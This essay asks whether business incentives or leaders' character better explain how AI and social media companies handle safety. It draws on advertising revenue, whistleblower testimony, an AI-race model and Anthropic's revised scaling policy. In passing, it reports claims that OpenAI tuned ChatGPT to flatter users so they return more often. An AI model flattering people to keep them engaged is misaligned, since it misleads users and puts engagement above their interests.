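# Whether incentives or leaders' character better explain how AI and platform companies handle safety and harm

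## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Suppose a social media company's own research finds that late-night notifications make some of its teenage users sleep less. The company could easily build a feature that stops notifications after ten in the evening. But teenagers who get no notifications open the app less often, so the company shows them fewer ads and earns less. Someone has to decide whether to switch the notifications off.

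AI companies face similar choices. A chatbot that flatters people may keep them talking longer. A few more weeks of safety testing may let a competitor release its model first. In each case, the company knows about a harm or a risk, and the option that would reduce it (the *safer choice*) costs money.

Some people think the business model, competition and investors determine how AI and platform companies handle safety and harm, and that it makes little difference who is in charge. Others think it depends on the honesty and priorities of the people at the top, so a different person in the same job would have decided differently. If incentives decide, replacing a chief executive is mostly wasted effort and only something like a law or a tax will help, whereas if leaders decide, the main concern is who gets the job and who can remove them.

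In this debate, an *incentive* is a gain or loss that a choice brings to a company or its leaders, whoever they are. Any chief executive would face the lost ad revenue in the notification case, for example. *Character* means a leader's lasting traits, such as honesty, caution and willingness to give up money or power for safety. A single generous decision is much weaker evidence of character than a pattern that persists when circumstances change.

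The incentive that critics of social media mention most is the *advertising model*, in which a company earns revenue by selling users' attention to advertisers, so more use brings more money. Companies measure that use as *engagement*, which covers time spent, clicks, posts and return visits. *Discretion* is how much a leader can give up without losing the post or causing the company to fail. If a leader has no discretion, the product will be the same whatever their character.

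### Who pays the companies, and who can remove their leaders

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Ads brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, has more varied sources of revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives its revenue for the same quarter as $127.58 billion, including $63.35 billion from search and related products, which are funded mainly by ads, and $30.71 billion from cloud computing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly sells subscriptions and access to its models, and took in $10 billion that quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic sells the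 same kinds of products under the name Claude, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's AI division, which also includes the social network X and a business that leases computing capacity to other AI companies, earned $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

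The power to remove a company's leaders varies even more than revenue does. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority there, so their hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is much easier to replace than Zuckerberg. Musk was due to control more than 82% of SpaceX's votes when it listed in June, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that his special shares let him elect most of the board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

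### A rule for the choice

The rule that follows is an illustration. Nobody has measured its quantities for a real company. Let C be what the safer choice costs the company, W what the leader is willing to give up for it, and D the leader's discretion, meaning what the leader can give up and still stay in charge. The company makes the safer choice only if C is no more than W and also no more than D:

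C ≤ W and C ≤ D

At a hypothetical company where D is $300 million, one possible leader is willing to give up $50 million for safety and another is willing to give up $200 million.

| Cost of the safer choice (C) | Leader with W = $50m | Leader with W = $200m | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20m | accepts | accepts | The fix is cheap enough for both |
| $100m | refuses | accepts | Character |
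| $250m | refuses | refuses | Both leaders' limits; a more willing leader could accept |
| $500m | refuses | refuses | Discretion; no leader could accept and stay |

When the cost is $100 million, the decision depends on the leader's character. When it is $500 million, character makes no difference, because even a third candidate willing to give up $1 billion would be removed, or the company would fail, if that person tried. More generally, two leaders decide differently only when the cost (C) is more than one of them is willing to give up (the lower W), no more than the other is willing to give up (the higher W), and within the amount a leader can give up without losing the job or causing the company to fail (D).

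People tend to miss the $250 million case. Swapping one of these leaders for the other changes nothing, so an observer could easily conclude that the company had no choice, even though it had an option that neither of these two leaders would take.

C is the money a company loses by fixing a harmful feature, minus what it avoids losing to lawsuits, fines and departing users. Meta booked a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for an agreement with US state attorneys general over teen mental health, Xinhua reported. If a fix loses $500 million in ad revenue but avoids $400 million in expected penalties, C is $100 million, and the choice moves from the bottom row of the table to the row where character decides. A law that raises expected penalties can lower C in this way even if leaders' views about teenagers stay the same.

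D is harder to measure, because voting control covers only half of it. Meta's example suggests that D can be very large. The company had $34.91 billion of capital spending in one quarter, and its free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) fell to negative $2.12 billion, yet Zuckerberg is still in charge. At that quarter's pace, Meta takes in $100 million of revenue in about three and a half hours. An incentive theorist can fairly reply that investors tolerate spending that promises growth and would object much more to a permanent cut in engagement. But investors can't fire Zuckerberg, so they would have to show their objection by selling their shares.

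Anthropic's seven co-founders hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders can't vote them out of control. But the company still needs its revenue to keep growing, because by Mowshowitz's count it has roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and $131 billion in hand.

The rule is too simple in at least three ways. First, it treats W as purely a matter of character, but W also depends on a leader's own wealth, because someone with billions in company stock loses more from the same fix than a salaried manager does. Second, it assumes that the company already knows about the harm, but a leader who would prefer not to know can decline to pay for the research. Third, it treats the decision as one person's, but most such questions never reach the chief executive. They go to a product team with an engagement target, which the leader may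 have set or inherited.

### What each side has to show

Those who favor incentives can show either that the safer choices that matter usually cost more than D, so that even a willing leader could not make them, or that the people who reach the top have such similarly low values of W that replacing one with another makes no difference. These claims are easy to confuse, but a scrupulous chief executive would be useless if the first were true and very useful if the second were. In the second case, the problem is that nobody appoints one.

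Those who favor character have to find important harms that cost less than D to repair, and then show that leaders differed over whether to pay for the repairs. Evidence that a leader behaved badly supports their case only if there is some reason to think that another plausible leader, with the same owners and competitors, would have behaved better.

Much of the writing on this subject doesn't consider how different leaders would act in the same position. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose to explain three AI companies' strategies by their leaders' motives. In its account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears catastrophe and thinks he must build powerful AI before reckless rivals do. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to be biggest and fastest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a scientist "forced to sprint in a race he didn't want." These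 portraits may well be accurate, but they describe three very different men who are all racing, which is roughly what an incentive theorist would predict. To support the character view, the article would have to say what Hassabis would have done in Altman's position.

The same gap appears in the case for incentives. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy page, observes that nearly the same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company, and concludes that "it was never realistic" to expect the mission to come before profit. That may be true. The page lists a year of conduct that it finds disappointing, but a board of unusually compliant people would also produce disappointing conduct under a better structure.

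### Two tests, and why the causes tangle

Cases where either the leader or the incentives changed, but not both, could separate the two explanations. For example, a chief executive might die or fall ill, and a successor might take over the same products, advertisers and owners. If the company then makes safer choices that it used to refuse, the leader mattered. In the reverse test, the leader stays but an incentive changes, such as when a legislature passes a tax or advertisers leave.

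A chief executive's sudden death is better evidence than a firing for separating the effects of character and incentives, because no one chooses when it happens. When a board dismisses a chief executive over falling revenue, the successor is usually told to raise revenue, so the leader and the incentives change at the same time.

Even in a clean test, a new leader may change nothing because D was too small or because the newcomer had much the same W as the old one. Both tests can also come out positive for the same decision. The leader with W of $50 million refuses a $100 million fix, but a successor with W of $200 million would accept it, and so would the original leader if a threatened fine brought C down to $40 million. Changing either the leader's character or the incentives would reverse the refusal, so there is no sensible way to assign a percentage of it to each. Researchers can instead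 ask which of the two accounts for more of the variation in what companies do, across the leaders and incentives that companies really have. Research on the *CEO effect*, the share of the differences between companies' results statistically attributed to who is chief executive, is one attempt to answer that.

The comparison is hard to make fairly because companies select their leaders. Imagine a hundred people able to run the company in the table, with values of W spread evenly from zero to $500 million. Investors want growth, so they back only the twenty whose W is below $100 million. Every chief executive we observe then refuses a $150 million fix. A historian who compares them will conclude that the person makes no difference, which is true of the people who got the job, but about seventy of the original hundred would have accepted the fix. In this example, incentives act through character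 because they determine what kind of person gets the job.

Leaders also shape incentives, because they choose business models. OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year just after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. That is a small share of the company's total revenue, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts at about $50 billion a year. But it gives every future head of OpenAI a reason to want more engagement, and that reason exists because of a choice the present leaders made. The present leaders are under pressure too, because the company's quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below internal projections.

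Founders also choose how much discretion they will have. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on companies that sell shares with unequal votes, usually so that founders keep control. These companies made up 41% of those going public in the United States in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens a personal incentive. The pledge is evidence about both their character and their incentives, because a disposition led them to make it and it changed the incentive that will act on them later.

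Researchers can partly separate incentives from character by choosing a date and counting whatever the founders chose before it as an incentive for later decisions, even if their character led to those choices. But a study of today's decisions will then give founders too little credit or blame for the situation they are in.

### Explaining a decision and blaming someone for it

Explaining a decision means identifying what would have had to be different for it to go the other way, while blaming someone for it means judging them against what they could and should have done. Arguments about technology companies often mix the two. Because explaining a decision by incentives can sound like excusing it, some people resist such explanations and others favor them.

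Under the rule, the leader who refused the $100 million fix had discretion to spend $300 million, and so could have paid for it and kept the job. The advertising model helps explain why the leader refused, since without it the fix would have cost little, but it doesn't excuse the refusal. If the fix had cost $500 million, the case for blaming the leader for refusing it would be much weaker. The leader could still be judged for not taking other steps, many of which cost little, such as telling the public about the harm, asking for a law that also bound competitors, or resigning. The cost of the fix doesn't explain at all why a leader would hide the research.

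A decision can also come from a leader's character without being wicked. An optimist who sincerely underrates a risk may do more damage than a cynic who sees it clearly. The best remedy also need not match the explanation. Even if one person's indifference explains why a company kept a harmful feature, a legislature may find it easier to make the feature unprofitable than to find and install someone who cares about the harm.

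## The case that advertising revenue drives the decisions

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at the company researching how to build and price its models, resigned the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

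Hitzig doesn't think advertising is immoral. AI is expensive to run, and she accepts that ads can cover the cost for people who couldn't otherwise afford it. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's rules but worried that later ones wouldn't, because OpenAI was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules." If she is right, the rules would fail even if the people who wrote them were sincere.

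### From attention to broken promises

The argument starts from the advertising model, in which revenue rises with users' attention. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021 and gave its internal documents to Congress, told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook wouldn't accept sessions that were 1% shorter, because that would also mean 1% less revenue (*Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

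Next, the company gives its product teams a measure of engagement to raise. Facebook's was called "meaningful social interactions," and it rose when people commented on or reshared posts. Haugen told the US Senate that bullying comments counted as meaningful too (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*, 2021). She said that Facebook had very little hierarchy and used metrics in place of internal governance. She also suspected that employees' bonuses depended on this metric, but called that her own interpretation.

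Harmful features can survive because they raise engagement, even if nobody wants the harm. One team tests a change, sees engagement go up and releases it. Months later, a safety team proposes to undo the change and has to explain why engagement should go down. The gain shows up in a short experiment, while the harm is slow, spread over many people and often not among any team's targets. Haugen's simplest example was a rule that people must open a link before resharing it. The rule censors no one, and she said Twitter had found that it significantly reduced misinformation. But it also slightly reduces growth, since reshares made up 35% of what people saw in some countries, and she said Facebook prioritized the reshares.

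The last step in the argument is that a company can easily promise restraint when it has no revenue to lose, but the promise comes under pressure once it does. Hitzig's evidence is Facebook, which in its early years told users that they would control their data and could vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also found that privacy changes Facebook had marketed as giving people more control had made private information public. Hitzig attributes this to gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

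The Facebook parallel is imperfect because Facebook already sold ads when it introduced user votes on its policies in 2009, and low turnout gave it another reason to end them in 2012, when fewer than 1% of users took part in the last one. But Mark Zuckerberg ran the company the whole time, so a change of leader can't explain why its promises eroded. Advertising revenue grew enormously over the same period, which makes this a rough test of what happens when only the incentive changes. The test is rough because Facebook also gained hundreds of millions of users and went public in those years.

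### What Haugen said about incentives and malice

Haugen's most quoted sentence on this subject, "No one at Facebook is malevolent, but the incentives are misaligned," comes from her 60 Minutes interview, in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, which aired two days before the Senate hearing. She didn't repeat it in her testimony. She told the senators, "Until the incentives change Facebook will not change." When Senator Rick Scott asked whether Facebook had been trying to reduce the harm to young people, she answered that, within the incentives they had, "they did the best they could."

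This evidence strongly supports the incentive explanation, but in the same week Haugen also said things that support the character explanation. In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), she blamed "deliberate choices" and said that the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but wouldn't do it. She told the senators that Facebook made about $40 billion a year in profit and could afford the fixes but was choosing not to make them, and that Zuckerberg was ultimately responsible.

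These statements are compatible. Haugen denied that Facebook's leaders were malicious, but she didn't deny that they had a choice. When a senator asked about Zuckerberg's responsibility, she said, "The metrics make the decision. Unfortunately, that itself is a decision." In terms of the rule C ≤ W and C ≤ D, she was saying that the cost of the safer choices (C) was well below what Zuckerberg's discretion allowed (D) but above what he was willing to give up (W). Her testimony therefore supports both the view that incentives explain what Facebook did and the view that a different person with Zuckerberg's votes could have done otherwise.

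Her evidence about motives has limits. She hadn't worked on child safety, as Facebook's spokesman pointed out during the hearing and she said herself, and she often inferred what executives thought from documents. Facebook disputed her account of its conduct. CNN's *We need to admit reality, Facebook whistleblower says* (2021) reported that Nick Clegg, then a vice president there, said the company couldn't control everything people posted and was doing rather well at reducing the bad and amplifying the good.

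### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used to be wary of ads. In 2024 he called them a "last resort," according to Tangermann in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. The Decoder's article on Hitzig's resignation, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, adds that he had described the kind of future she fears as a dystopia.

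On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that ads were coming and published five principles for them in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Advertising supports the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone.
- Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always labeled and kept separate.
- Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
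- Users can turn off personalization, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid tier without them.
- OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience before revenue.

OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began in February and covered adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. Ads appeared below the answers, and OpenAI kept them out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Free users could refuse ads by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI also promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" in its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

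Within six weeks, OpenAI's ad business was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). The rate had passed $1 billion by August 31, when OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported tens of thousands of advertisers, and it has since reached the $3 billion mentioned earlier. By October the program covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

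OpenAI projected $2.5 billion of ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost*. The published yearly rates assume that sales from a short period will continue at the same pace for a full year, so they differ from actual revenue for the year. If sales rose smoothly between those rates, ads will have brought in less than $1 billion in 2026 as a whole. Despite the fast growth, that would leave OpenAI well short of its projection and give it a reason to push harder on ads.

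ChatGPT's ads have changed a good deal since February. In June, OpenAI added larger formats with buttons such as "shop now," and one format could show three or four ads side by side, according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. In October, ads, which had appeared below answers, also began appearing while users wait for a response, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

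OpenAI also changed how it picks ads and charges for them. During the February test, it said it would put the ad most relevant to the conversation first. By October it was running auctions, using a custom language model to infer what the user wanted from several turns of conversation, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as purchases. Many put a tracking tool on their websites so that OpenAI can learn what people did after clicking. They can also use custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually lists of particular people to reach.

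### Has Hitzig's prediction come true?

Nothing OpenAI has announced breaks any of its five published principles, so by that test advertising revenue has not driven its decisions so far. In August it repeated that ads are labeled, that they don't affect answers and that advertisers can't read conversations. EconoTimes reported that the software that selects ads also runs separately from the software that writes replies.

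Everything around the principles has changed, including the position of the ads. Hitzig listed "at the bottom of answers" among the rules OpenAI had promised to follow, but OpenAI had written only that it would test ads there "to start." The October ads therefore depart from the rule as Hitzig understood it but are consistent with OpenAI's wording. I suspect most readers in January understood the rule the way she did. Custom audiences are similarly in tension with the promise to prevent narrow targeting, but OpenAI did not specify in that promise how narrow was too narrow.

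The principle about time spent matters most to the argument and is the hardest for outsiders to check, because nobody can tell from an ad whether OpenAI trains ChatGPT to keep people talking. It is also missing from two later statements. The February announcement ended with a list of what would "always remain true," which covered independent answers, private conversations and user control. The August post restated much the same commitments. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the principle, though. In June its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the company wanted people to judge its ads by whether they helped users get things done, according to AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes*.

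Charging for clicks and purchases may weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, since a user who asks one question and buys a tent is worth more than one who chats all evening and buys nothing. But it strengthens the incentive to influence what people buy, which conflicts more with the promise of independent answers. Separate software keeps an advertiser's bid out of today's reply, but it doesn't determine how OpenAI will train the next model.

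Ten months of good behavior is also weak evidence, because the rules have cost little to keep. Suppose keeping one of them costs OpenAI 5% of its ad revenue. The percentage is invented, but the revenue figures are those reported above. Suppose also that the limits of the two leaders in the earlier example are yearly sums, and that both leaders have plenty of discretion.

| Yearly ad revenue | Cost of keeping the rule | Leader with W = $50m | Leader with W = $200m |
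| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million (rate in March 2026) | $5 million | keeps it | keeps it |
| $3 billion (rate in early December 2026) | $150 million | drops it | keeps it |
| $100 billion (projection for 2030) | $5 billion | drops it | drops it |

The table illustrates Hitzig's prediction with numbers. Both leaders keep the rule at first, so their early records look the same, and both eventually drop it without having become worse people. The prediction could fail, though, because it assumes that each leader will give up a fixed sum. A leader who would always give up 5% of ad revenue, however large it became, would keep the rule in every row. The argument depends on whether executives think about such sacrifices as sums or as shares, and I don't know of any good evidence on that.

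Most of the pressure is probably still to come. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so $3 billion a year is about $2.50 per user. Even if the number of users doubled, $100 billion would require about $42 per user, roughly seventeen times as much. To reach that, OpenAI would have to show each person more ads, make the ads more persuasive, or charge much more for them.

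### Replies to the argument

Altman makes a serious point when he replies that ads bring AI to people who can't pay for a subscription. The Information reported that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users, then nearly 900 million a week, didn't subscribe. Someone has to cover the cost of serving them, and Hitzig agrees that keeping access broad is important. But Altman's reply only explains why OpenAI sells ads. It doesn't answer her question about whether the rules for them will last.

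She also thinks there are other ways to pay for free access or enforce the rules. Businesses that use AI to do work employees once did could pay a surcharge that subsidizes everyone else. A board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding power over which conversations a company may use for advertising. Or a cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health records. She concedes that none of these would be easy. Each would change the company's incentives or take some decisions away from its leaders, without relying on finding better leaders.

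An example in Hitzig's own essay supports the view that incentives matter but weakens the claim that advertising is the special problem. She cites reports that OpenAI was already optimizing for the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, probably by making it more flattering. She published the essay in the week that the ads test began, so ad revenue can't have been the cause. The expectation of ads might have been, but she offers no evidence for that. Even without ads, OpenAI would want people to keep coming back, because subscriptions depend on it and investors value a company with more users more highly.

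Others reply that advertisers themselves punish harm because brands don't want to appear next to hate speech, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI is developing tools to reassure advertisers about what their ads appear beside, and Haugen testified that advertisers had asked Facebook whether they should resume advertising after riots and after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. But she also said that Facebook gave its sales staff talking points in which it claimed to take down all the hate speech it found, when it was catching only 3% to 5%. Pressure from advertisers doesn't help much if they can't check what the company tells them. They also have little reason to notice harms that happen out of sight of their ads, such as a teenager losing sleep or a lonely person coming to depend on a chatbot.

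Advertisers can also push companies in the wrong direction. Several days before the August milestone, ad agencies were complaining publicly that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. The obvious way to satisfy them is to use more of what ChatGPT knows about people. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* predicts that it will get harder to keep conversation data from advertisers as they demand more measurable results.

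Haugen herself thought a less toxic Facebook might earn more after five or ten years, because people who have bad experiences there use it less. If so, the advertising model rewards short-term thinking more than harm itself, and experiments are needed to find out whether harm is profitable.

I think the strongest reply is that selling ads is itself a leader's decision. No law required OpenAI to do it, and Anthropic refuses to. Hitzig answers that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and Anthropic makes its money differently, so refusing ads costs it much less. That is true, but this difference also comes from leaders' decisions. OpenAI's leaders chose to give a costly product to hundreds of millions of people before the company had a way to pay for it.

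Either incentives or character could explain Altman's change of mind. He called ads a last resort, then introduced them two years later, when OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter, which suggests that incentives drove the decision. But a last resort is something a person expects to use if money gets tight. Someone with a firmer objection might have charged more, grown more slowly or cut back the free version. In March 2026, dropping ads would have cost OpenAI about $100 million a year in revenue. By December it would have cost about thirty times as much, and far fewer of the people who might plausibly run the company would accept that loss.

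## Whether competition and investors push AI companies away from safety or toward it

Anthropic refuses to sell ads, which removes one incentive to neglect safety. But a company can also neglect safety because it fears that being careful will let a rival get ahead.

Falling behind is expensive for a *frontier AI company*, one that develops the most capable general AI models, because it has to commit to buying computing power long before it knows what it will earn. Data centers that open late would hurt both Anthropic's growth and its profit margins, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Investors supply much of the money. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026), and another $81 billion in November in the largest stock market listing on record (The San Francisco Focal, *Anthropic Pushes Back Training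 of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks*, 2026). People who buy at those prices expect rapid growth, which depends on having a model about as good as any competitor's.

Investors may also pay less for a company that promises restraint. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors discount the stock. The record sum Anthropic raised suggests that few investors were much concerned. Perhaps they liked the public purpose or didn't expect it to cost them anything.

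### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to show how the fear of losing can make careful people take risks. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

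A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both take full precautions, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each has an even chance of winning. There is no risk of disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Even with a 10% risk of disaster if it wins, its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety, and so on.

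They stop when both reach 0.5. A team that went on to 0.4 would win more often, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed careful. People call it a *race to the bottom* when competitors each cut safety because any one that didn't would lose its position.

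The general formula comes from comparing what a small cut in safety gains with what it costs. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time with n teams. The gain and the cost are equal when:

s = µ / (e × n), or full safety if that comes to more than 1

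More teams therefore mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose has less to lose by gambling. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes things worse. With µ and e still at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
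| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

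In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers knew almost nothing, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's companies know far more about each other, since they publish test scores and can try each other's products. The San Francisco Focal reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a small gap would leave the leader little room for caution.

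People usually cite the model to show that incentives matter, but enmity (e) can also reflect a leader's character. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example with no information, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. A winner-take-all market would raise e whoever was in charge, but so would a leader who can't bear to see a particular rival succeed.

The model has a single race with a single winner, and it leaves out a lot, including laws and customers. It also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, which is too optimistic for companies that can go bankrupt and leave others with most of the damage.

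### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules on the protections its models need as they become more dangerous. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. In the racing model, a team that made such a promise would risk losing the race.

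Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It kept its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends security strong enough to keep governments from stealing its models.

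Some promises in an appendix depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match them, and delay if it has to.
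- If one competitor finds a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

What Anthropic promises to do when it is ahead closely resembles what the leading team does in the model. That team gives up its lead to improve safety, but no more than its lead.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that one company might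 be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the protections those thresholds required in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company about as much. He also thought the prospect of such burdensome requirements was distorting the company's judgments of risk. He wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain," because he thinks burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety.

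The racing model can be used to test the claim that one company's restraint might make the world less safe. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but the figures below follow from their assumptions for two teams that know nothing about capability, with µ and e both set to 1.

| Our team's safety | Rival's safety | Our team's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
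| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.82 (the rival's best response) | 33% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.5 (the rival doesn't respond) | 13% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 (a reckless rival) | 25% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.2 (a reckless rival that doesn't respond) | 2% | 78% |

If the rival responds in its own interest, a firm promise of restraint by one team works very well, because the rival can then win while taking less risk and becomes more careful too. Restraint backfires only against a rival that is much more reckless and stays that way. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on what its competitors are like, and the policy includes no evidence about that. But the model doesn't count the safety research that a company can do only while it is near the front, and including it would help Anthropic's case.

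Critics focused more on the promise than on the theory. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. A third noted that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when the company went public. A fourth thought that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to give up things that were good for human survival, the company should tell everyone as loudly as it could.

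Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but he points out that the company could always revise it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, found that a footnote to the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same danger threshold. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they think a pause would have warned the world in a way that a published report won't. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they concluded that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

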